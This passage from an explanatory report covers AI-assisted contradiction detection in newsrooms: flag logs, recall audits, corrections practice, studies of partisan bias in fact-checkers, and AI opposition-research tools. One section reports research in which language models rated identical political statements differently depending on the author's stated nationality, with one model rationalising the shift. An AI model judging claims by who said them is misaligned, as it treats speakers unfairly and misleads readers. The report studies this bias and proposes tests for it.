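A newsroom needs a log of every flag, including those it rejects, to find out which errors recur. Each entry should record the tool's version, its explanation, the saved source, both readers' decisions and the reason for any rejection. The log can also become evidence in court, either that the newsroom checked carefully or that an editor published a claim after a reader had rejected it.

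The numbers in this example are invented. In one month, a tool examines 20,000 statements and raises 200 flags. The first reader accepts 54, the second rejects 4 of those, and 50 survive. The tool's precision is 50/200, or 25%. The log gives these reasons for the 150 rejections:

| Reason for rejection | Flags | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The surrounding text resolved the conflict | 62 | Give the model longer passages |
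| Facts or figures had changed between the statements | 38 | Include dates and search for later events |
| The statements covered different places or groups | 24 | Define a contradiction more precisely |
| The transcript or speaker was wrong | 17 | Check the recording before comparing |
| The explanation contained words missing from the source | 9 | Reject quotations that don't match the saved text |

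The newsroom should first fix errors caused by missing context, because they waste the most work. But the nine invented wordings may be more dangerous, since a false quotation can look like conclusive evidence. A precision of 25% is acceptable if journalists have time to check 200 flags, and it doesn't mean that 75% of published accusations are wrong. The four flags that only the second reader stopped better indicate what might reach print.

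The log cannot show what the tool missed, so the newsroom also draws a random sample of 600 from the 19,800 unflagged statements. Readers check them without the tool and find three that it should have flagged:

estimated missed cases = 19,800 × 3/600 = 99

estimated recall = 50 / (50 + 99) ≈ 34%

The tool probably missed more cases than it found, but the three missed cases in the audit are too few for a precise estimate. With 95% confidence, the tool missed between about 20 and 290 cases, which puts its recall (the share of cases it caught) between 15% and 71%. If the newsroom repeated the audit monthly for a year with similar results, it would have 36 missed cases in 7,200 statements, and the range for recall would narrow to roughly 27% to 42%. Even if an audit of 600 statements found no missed cases, the tool could plausibly have missed up to about 100.

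Sampling is harder for contradictions, because a reader cannot recognise one from a single statement. Someone has to search the politician's earlier record for each sampled statement, so the newsroom may have to use smaller samples and combine several months of them. Checking only pairs that the software retrieved and then rejected would be quicker, but would miss every contradiction it failed to retrieve.

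### Correcting what gets through

A public corrections record catches errors that internal checks miss, because readers and the people accused can report them and see how they were handled. Ireland's The Journal *FactCheck* lists changes since 2016 and promises to explain any changed verdict in the article. The list shows five changed verdicts, three of which went from "mostly false" to "true" or "mostly true".

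One was a claim by the Taoiseach, Ireland's prime minister, that 400 people were buying their first home every week. After The Journal published its fact-check in 2023, his office sent figures from the banking industry, and The Journal changed its verdict to "true". In another case, a campaigner, Maria Steen, had told the fact-checkers before publication that her claim about Catholic schools covered only three measures of diversity. They later agreed that they had not properly taken this into account. In the third case, the only mistake was a wrong label. The list does not mention AI in any of these cases, so newsrooms need a way to correct false accusations whether or not they use AI.

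Full Fact's *Corrections Log* covers three years and includes small errors as well as serious ones. In September 2026, the charity corrected an article that had misquoted a politician as saying "thousands of acres" of farmland instead of "thousands of square miles". A square mile is 640 acres, so the article greatly understated his claim. The log has 12 entries for 2026 up to 23 October. A newsroom with fewer corrections is not necessarily more accurate, because it may just be less willing to admit mistakes.

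A correction should state what was wrong, appear with the original article and reach the outlets that copied the article. The newsroom also has to update its claim-matching database and any chatbot that uses it to answer readers. If the old "mostly false" verdict on the Taoiseach's accurate claim stayed in such a database, the software could flag the claim again each time he repeated it.

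## Political bias and partisan use

A newsroom can treat parties unfairly even if it verifies every automated flag before publication. It might check one party's politicians far more often than another's. Its software or staff might judge the same words more harshly when they come from one party. A campaign can also use an accurate tool only on its opponents.

Political bias and partisan use need separate evidence. Counting how often each politician is checked doesn't show whether a tool applies the same standard to both parties' statements, and a campaign can use even an unbiased tool to check only one side.

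### Whom American fact-checkers choose

Chuai, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Is Fact-Checking Politically Neutral?*, collected 35,014 statements that PolitiFact and Snopes, another large American fact-checking site, had checked between 2008 and 2023. They searched the statements for the names of 3,703 Republicans and Democrats, and 9,308 statements contained at least one of those names. They sorted the verdicts into true and false, counting mixed ratings such as "Half True" as false. Leaving out the mixed ratings gave similar results.

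Similar numbers of statements mainly mentioned Republicans (4,403) and Democrats (4,455). But the odds of mainly mentioning Democrats were 88% higher for false statements than for true ones, while the odds of mainly mentioning Republicans were 26.5% lower. Odds are the share of statements that mainly mention a party divided by the share that don't. For example, if 10% of true statements mainly mentioned Democrats, about 17% of false ones would.

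The names in this result are those of the people a statement is about, not the person who made it, so the result does not show that fact-checkers mostly catch Democrats lying. One of the false statements, for example, claimed that WikiLeaks had shown how John Podesta, Hillary Clinton's campaign chairman, rigged polls, and a fact-check of that claim defends a Democrat. When the researchers also measured angry and contemptuous language, they found that the false statements tended to favour Republicans and the true ones Democrats. That measure is rough, because an angry sentence that names a Democrat counts as pro-Republican even if the anger is aimed at someone else.

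The researchers could identify the politician behind some of the statements in the PolitiFact collection. Republicans had made 8,053 of these and Democrats 5,640, so PolitiFact had checked Republicans more often.

### Why totals do not settle the question

These invented newsrooms show what a count of published verdicts leaves out:

| Newsroom | False claims made (Party A / Party B) | False claims exposed (A / B) | Share exposed (A / B) |
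|---|---|---|---|
| North | 600 / 300 | 60 / 30 | 10% / 10% |
| South | 450 / 450 | 60 / 30 | 13% / 7% |
| East | 600 / 300 | 45 / 45 | 7.5% / 15% |

North and South publish identical totals, but only South is harder on Party A. A false claim from Party B is twice as likely as one from Party A to appear in East's articles, even though East appears balanced.

One party might make more false claims than another because its politicians are less accurate, or because it is in government and they speak more. A newsroom that checks a prime minister before a backbencher, as most readers would want, will expose a larger share of the governing party's errors. A fair comparison between parties therefore needs politicians of similar rank and a count of everything they said.

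Researchers seldom have such a count. Chuai and colleagues say their data cannot separate biased selection from a real difference in how much misinformation each side produces. They cite earlier research finding that widely shared false political statements in the United States more often favour Republicans, which would explain the gap without any bias. However, they also note that some of this research relies on fact-checkers' own verdicts, so it is not fully independent evidence that the fact-checkers chose fairly.

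Automated monitoring could supply the missing count, as it did in the Italian trial. But the software is also selective. Claim detectors tend to miss vague boasts, so they will flag a party less often if its politicians avoid numbers. If a newsroom has checked one party heavily for ten years, its claim matcher will keep sending it more leads about that party.

### Comparing fact-checkers with one another

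Another approach is to compare organisations that cover the same politicians. Singh, Masud and Chakraborty (2024), in *Independent fact-checking organizations exhibit a departure from political neutrality*, did this for three American and three Indian fact-checkers, using articles from 2018 to 2023. They asked GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, whether each article improved a politician's image, damaged it or presented a balanced view. They then calculated a score for each politician:

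score = (articles that improve the image − articles that damage it) / all articles about the politician

| Fact-checker | Average score | Score for one opposition leader |
|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact (US) | −0.10 | Trump: −0.48 |
| Snopes (US) | −0.28 | Trump: −0.61 |
| Check Your Fact (US) | −0.12 | Trump: −0.48 |
| Alt News (India) | −0.28 | Rahul Gandhi: −0.28 |
| Boom (India) | −0.19 | Rahul Gandhi: −0.07 |
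| OpIndia (India) | −0.25 | Rahul Gandhi: −0.66 |

The researchers treat zero as neutral, which is a poor standard for fact-checking because a politician who often makes false claims will score well below zero even if the fact-checker is fair. Trump's scores are therefore weak evidence of bias, especially as all three American organisations gave him similar scores.

The Indian scores are more informative because all three organisations covered Gandhi in the same years, so his conduct cannot explain why OpIndia's articles were so much harsher than Boom's. OpIndia was also about 34 times as negative about Gandhi's Congress party as about the governing BJP, while Alt News and Boom were somewhat more negative about the BJP. A ratio this large can arise simply because the BJP figure is close to zero, so its direction is more reliable than its size. The comparison shows that the organisations differ,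 but not which one covers politicians most fairly.

Much of the difference may come from the choice of stories. The organisations overlapped almost completely in the politicians they mentioned most, but less in the subjects they covered. GPT-3.5 may also have added some bias. Two reviewers found that about 90% of its image labels were right, but the errors could affect one party more than another.

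*FACTors* (Altuncu, Başkent and colleagues, 2025) collects 118,112 fact-checked claims that 39 organisations published in English between 1995 and 2025. All 39 had signed an international or European code that calls for non-partisanship. The researchers ran the articles through a model that classifies text as left, centre or right, and averaged the results for each organisation. More organisations leaned left than right, although a significant number leaned right. They do not consider these scores decisive. A fact-check of a speech has to repeat what the politician said, so the model may partly be classifying the politician's language rather than the fact-checker's.

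The same collection identifies 2,977 claims that more than one organisation appears to have checked. Comparing verdicts on these claims is a better way to separate how fact-checkers judge claims from how they choose them, because opposite verdicts on the same claim cannot result from the choice of claims. Altuncu and colleagues describe an earlier comparison by Lee and others, who found 749 claims that both PolitiFact and Snopes had checked. The ratings differed in 228 cases, but only one real conflict remained after the researchers allowed for the organisations' different rating scales.

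That is good evidence that the two organisations apply similar standards to the same claim. It cannot rule out a bias that both share, and it covers only claims that both chose to check. Critics who suspect these organisations of bias therefore have more reason to examine which claims they choose than where their verdicts differ.

### When the same words come from someone else

The most direct test for unequal judgment is to keep a statement the same and change only the speaker, and people often fail this test. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) describes a 2018 experiment by Hanel and colleagues in which Democrats and Republicans read politically uncontroversial sayings. Participants agreed more with a saying when they thought it came from a politician in their own party, and less when they thought it came from one in the rival party.

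Language models can also judge the same statement differently depending on who is said to have written it. For *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025), Germani and Spitale asked four models, including OpenAI's o3-mini and the Chinese model DeepSeek Reasoner, how far they agreed with various political statements. The researchers either gave no source or attributed the text to a person from China or the United States. All four models agreed less when the text was attributed to a Chinese person, and DeepSeek Reasoner's agreement changed the most. For one statement supporting Taiwan's independence, agreement fell from 85% to 0%.

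The researchers changed the author's nationality, not the author's party, so the size of the effect is weak evidence of how a current model would treat Labour and Conservative politicians. But the Taiwan answer came with an explanation that a Chinese person would be expected to share the Chinese government's position. A model checking for contradictions could similarly compare a Conservative's call for higher taxes with what Conservatives usually say, and flag a contradiction even though she has wanted higher taxes throughout her career. Politicians who often disagree with their party would be most exposed to this error. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* cautions that a model's written reasoning can suggest such an explanation but doesn't prove how the model reached its answer.

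The 2025 inconsistency benchmark omits party names, so researchers cannot use it to detect this kind of bias. However, Sagimbayeva and colleagues published their annotators' self-reported political leanings, which other researchers can use to examine whether left- and right-leaning annotators saw inconsistencies in different places.

### How to run a party-swap test

Nobody appears to have published a test of a contradiction detector that changes only the politician's party, but a newsroom can run one. It collects pairs of statements that a politician from either party could plausibly have made, for example about police budgets. Readers who do not know the source decide which pairs conflict. The newsroom then runs each pair through the tool once with Party A's name and once with Party B's, changing nothing else. A third run without a party name helps to show whether the tool flags too many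 contradictions for one party or too few for the other.

Suppose the results for 500 pairs look like this:

| Share of pairs flagged | No party named | Party A | Party B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 pairs without a conflict | 5% | 5% | 9% |
| 100 pairs with a real conflict | 80% | 82% | 78% |

The gap between the parties is four percentage points in both rows, but the evidence is much stronger in the first. Because the tool judges the same pairs under both names, the calculation depends on the pairs where the name changed the answer. If *a* is the number flagged only under Party A's name, *b* the number flagged only under Party B's, and *n* the number of pairs tested, then:

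standard error = √(a + b − (a − b)²/n) / n

The true gap usually lies within about two standard errors of the measured one. If, in the first row, the tool flagged 22 pairs only under Party B's name and 6 only under Party A's, the standard error is 1.3 points and the true gap is probably between 1.4 and 6.6 points. If, in the second row, it flagged 7 pairs only under Party A's name and 3 only under Party B's, the range is about −2 to 10 points, which includes zero, so the gap could be due to chance.

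In the hypothetical archive of one politician's statements described earlier, a four-point gap in false-alarm rates would raise the number of wrong flags from about 2,400 to 4,400. Even if journalists rejected nearly all of them, a Party B politician would face more questions about her record and more errors that journalists failed to catch.

The newsroom should run each version several times, use the most common answer, and repeat the whole test whenever the supplier updates the model. If it tests the names of 20 individual politicians at the standard 5% significance level, it should expect about one to look unusual by chance.

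A tool can pass the name-swapping test and still be biased. The test changes the names but not the rest of the wording, so it cannot show whether a tool misreads a style of speech more common in one party. It also doesn't check how the statements were selected, so a tool could pass even if the newsroom gives it only one party's speeches.

### Campaigns that research their opponents

Sagimbayeva and colleagues warn that parties might use inconsistency detection to harass their opponents. Campaigns have long searched opponents' records for damaging material, and a consultant told Deseret News (2026) that many in his trade already use AI for this.

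The best-documented case of partisan use is a public collection of research on 37 Republican candidates that American Bridge 21st Century (2026), a Democratic campaign group, launched in January 2026. An AI agent searches the collection and writes summaries with links to the original sources. Users can also connect it to chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude and ask for reports on a candidate's voting record or weaknesses. In its announcement, the group promises to turn chatbots into "fast, precise, fact-driven weapons" and admits that chatbots without such a connection invent things and misunderstand context.

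The links are a safeguard because readers can open the sources and check them. But the collection covers no Democrats. A voter using it to compare a Republican and a Democrat running for the Senate could learn a great deal about the Republican's reversals but nothing about the Democrat's.

Speed is the main selling point of Civly, a start-up founded by the anti-Trump campaigner Dan Barkhuff. According to Campaigns & Elections' *How a Startup is Using AI to Streamline Opposition Research*, it searches property and criminal records, campaign donations and social media histories. It can also detect an opponent's post on X and write a script for an attack advertisement within minutes. That speed leaves little time to read the context, and a campaign has no professional duty to ask the opponent for an explanation. Barkhuff says everything Civly finds has a source, and that campaigns can choose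 which sources to include.

Other companies offer similar services, such as RivalMind AI, which automates dossiers on candidates, according to Schneier on Security's *AI and the Future of American Politics*. Although the two most detailed examples are Democratic, Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) reports that Republican campaigns have adopted AI faster overall. Republican strategists use it to scan social media for public opinion trends, while the Democratic National Committee has barred its staff from using ChatGPT and Claude.

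These accounts come mostly from people who run campaigns or sell tools to them, and none includes an error rate or a count of the findings that reached voters. They show that one-sided AI research exists, but not that it has led to harassment. A campaign could harass a town councillor by sending her 40 automatically written questions a day about old remarks, then advertising that she "refused to answer" 39 of them. Each question might be reasonable on its own, but she would have no staff to answer them all.

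### Asking Grok about the other side

Ordinary users of X can also use AI during a political argument by tagging Grok, the platform's chatbot, under a post and asking whether it is true. Grok replies publicly. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) examined more than 1.5 million such requests to Grok and a rival bot, Perplexity, made between February and September 2025.

People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while the reverse was true of Perplexity. Users from both parties were more likely to ask about posts by Republicans, and both bots were more likely to rate those posts inaccurate. Democrats targeting Republicans therefore cannot fully explain the pattern. Republicans may have wanted to confirm their own side's claims, or Republican posts may have been more visible. *Request a Note* (2025), a study of X's Community Notes, found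 that when users requested notes on posts, volunteers were also more likely to add them if the post's author leaned right. It suggests that the volunteers' own politics may have played a part.

When both bots rated the same post, their verdicts matched 52.6% of the time, and in 13.6% of cases one called the post true and the other false. A partisan who consults both can then quote the more convenient verdict. Professional fact-checkers also disagree about such posts. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) describes a later version of the study, in which Grok agreed with a professional on 57.9% of ratings and the professionals agreed with one another on 59.3%.

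In an experiment by Renault and colleagues with 1,592 Americans, fact-checks by the chatbots Grok and Perplexity changed the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks do. But Republicans and Democrats responded differently when they knew a check came from Grok, which did not happen with Perplexity. A newsroom that publishes a well-known chatbot's verdict may therefore lose some readers because of the brand, even if the verdict is right.

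Few people seem to use Grok for open abuse. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, used a language model to classify 169,137 requests from spring 2025 by purpose. About 18% asked for verification, 12.5% were part of a debate and 0.4% were harassment. These figures probably miss some hostile use, because a polite "Is this true?" counts as verification even if hundreds of opponents post it under the same politician's message. Wack and Warren looked only at requests from January and February 2026 that were phrased as fact-checks, and classified 24% as rhetorical or containing no real question. Some users tagged the bot to mock the original poster.

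Among 19,042 questioned posts that Grok labelled true or false, it labelled 51.4% true. Grok's labels may be wrong, but they suggest that being questioned is poor evidence against a politician. A campaign that collected only the "false" answers about an opponent would leave out the times the opponent was right.

### Accurate fact-checks, selectively shared

Partisans treat professional fact-checks in much the same way. In *Partisan selective sharing*, Shin and Thorson (2017) found that partisans on Twitter during the 2012 US presidential election mainly shared fact-checks that praised their own candidate or criticised the opponent, so their followers saw a narrow selection.

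Sharing fact-checks selectively can mislead people even if every fact-check is correct and the fact-checker chose claims fairly. For example, an organisation might check 20 claims by each of two candidates and find that each made 10 true and 10 false ones. If a supporter of the first candidate shares only the checks of that candidate's true claims and the opponent's false ones, followers who see nothing else will conclude that the first candidate is always right and the opponent is always wrong.

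Published fact-checks are mostly critical, which makes them easier to share selectively. Wack and Warren cite research in which "True" and "Mostly True" verdicts made up only 11% of PolitiFact's articles and 29% of those on Snopes. Community Notes' rules prevent notes that confirm a post from appearing under it, though contributors still wrote 2,981 such notes on the posts in Wack and Warren's study. Lists of uncorrected errors, such as Full Fact's list of MPs, carry the same risk if a party simply counts the names.

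### When opponents' scrutiny is useful

A fact found by a political rival is still true. Opponents have the motive and often the money to search thousands of pages that no reporter has time to read, particularly in local races that fact-checkers rarely cover. A politician who knows that opponents are searching her record also has a reason to explain a change of position before someone else reveals it.

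Voters can learn from openly partisan sources. *Partisan Fact-Checkers' Warnings Can Effectively Correct Individuals' Misbeliefs About Political Misinformation* (2025) reports an experiment in which people gave false news stories an average accuracy rating of 3.31 when they saw no warning. With a warning from a fact-checker labelled as partisan, the rating fell to about 2.3, whether or not the fact-checker shared their politics. Ratings of real news did not change significantly. This supports letting partisans expose falsehoods, but readers who accept accurate warnings from the other side may also accept misleading ones.

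Opposition research misleads when it leaves out something that would change a fair reader's mind, as the California Democrats' billboard about Bill Essayli's budget vote did. It can also mislead by covering only one candidate. If a campaign searches ten years of one candidate's record and finds 15 reversals, voters may think she is unusually unreliable, although a similar search of her opponent's record might find 20.

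A journalist who receives such a dossier can check each item as she would a statement flagged by a tool whose precision is unknown. She should also run the same search on the candidate whose campaign sent it. If she publishes, she should normally tell readers that the material came from an opponent. If she promised the source anonymity, she can still say that it came from a rival campaign.

### Remedies and what they cost

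The simplest protection against unequal selection is a rule to monitor every party in the same way, for example by following the official accounts of all candidates for the same office and recording all their debates. A newsroom with two reporters may then spend hours on candidates who have no chance of winning, which leaves less time for the politicians with the most power. The rule should apply to what the newsroom examines, not to what it publishes, because a quota of equal "false" verdicts for each party would create false balance. It would turn the invented newsroom North into East, which hides the fact that one party makes twice as many false claims.

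Chuai and colleagues recommend that fact-checkers also be open about how they select claims. Published criteria let readers complain when a newsroom ignores a claim that meets them. Specific criteria are easier to enforce, but they are also easier for politicians to evade, for example by leaving out numbers if a newsroom announces that it checks only claims with numbers. Broad criteria such as "importance" are harder to evade, but a newsroom can use them to justify almost any choice.

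Party-blind review aims to keep reviewers from judging parties unequally. Someone hides the speaker's name and party before a reviewer decides whether two statements conflict. This takes extra work, and it fails when the reviewer recognises a famous phrase. It also removes relevant context, such as whether the speaker was a minister defending a coalition agreement. To address this, the reviewer can record a first decision without the name, then see the full context and explain any change. If the changes mostly help one party, they may reflect bias. Hiding names at this stage does not correct a list of flagged statements that was already one-sided.

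Open methods help outsiders find such problems. A newsroom can publish its instructions to the model, the accounts it monitors and the number of flags it rejected for each party. It should not publish the rejected flags, because that would spread accusations it knows to be wrong. Campaigns can also use published methods to copy the tool for one-sided research or to learn how to phrase claims so that the tool misses them. Openness does not make research neutral, since American Bridge 21st Century also publishes its material for others to build on.

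Fact-checkers could reduce the harm from selective sharing by publishing more "true" verdicts and showing a politician's whole record beside each new verdict. But confirming accurate claims leaves less time to check false ones, and a summary of the record can mislead if the newsroom mostly checked claims it already doubted.

An outside audit gives the strongest evidence about selection, because independent researchers can draw a random sample of each party's statements and see which false ones the newsroom covered. It also takes the most work of any remedy. In the Italian research, about 0.7% of statements were both checkable and incorrect. At that rate, auditors would need about 14,000 statements from each party to find 100 false ones. Even if software first removed everything uncheckable, they would still have to verify about 500 claims per party. For two parties, that is more than four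 times the number of verdicts Full Fact produced during the 2024 general election campaign. The software might also discard one party's checkable claims more often, so the auditors would have to read a sample of what it removed.

Most fact-checking organisations are too small to pay for a full audit alone. Several could share one, or a university could run it, provided the funder has no stake in the result. A party-swap test costs far less because it needs only a few hundred pairs and some computing time. A small newsroom could start with that and keep the records that a fuller audit would need.
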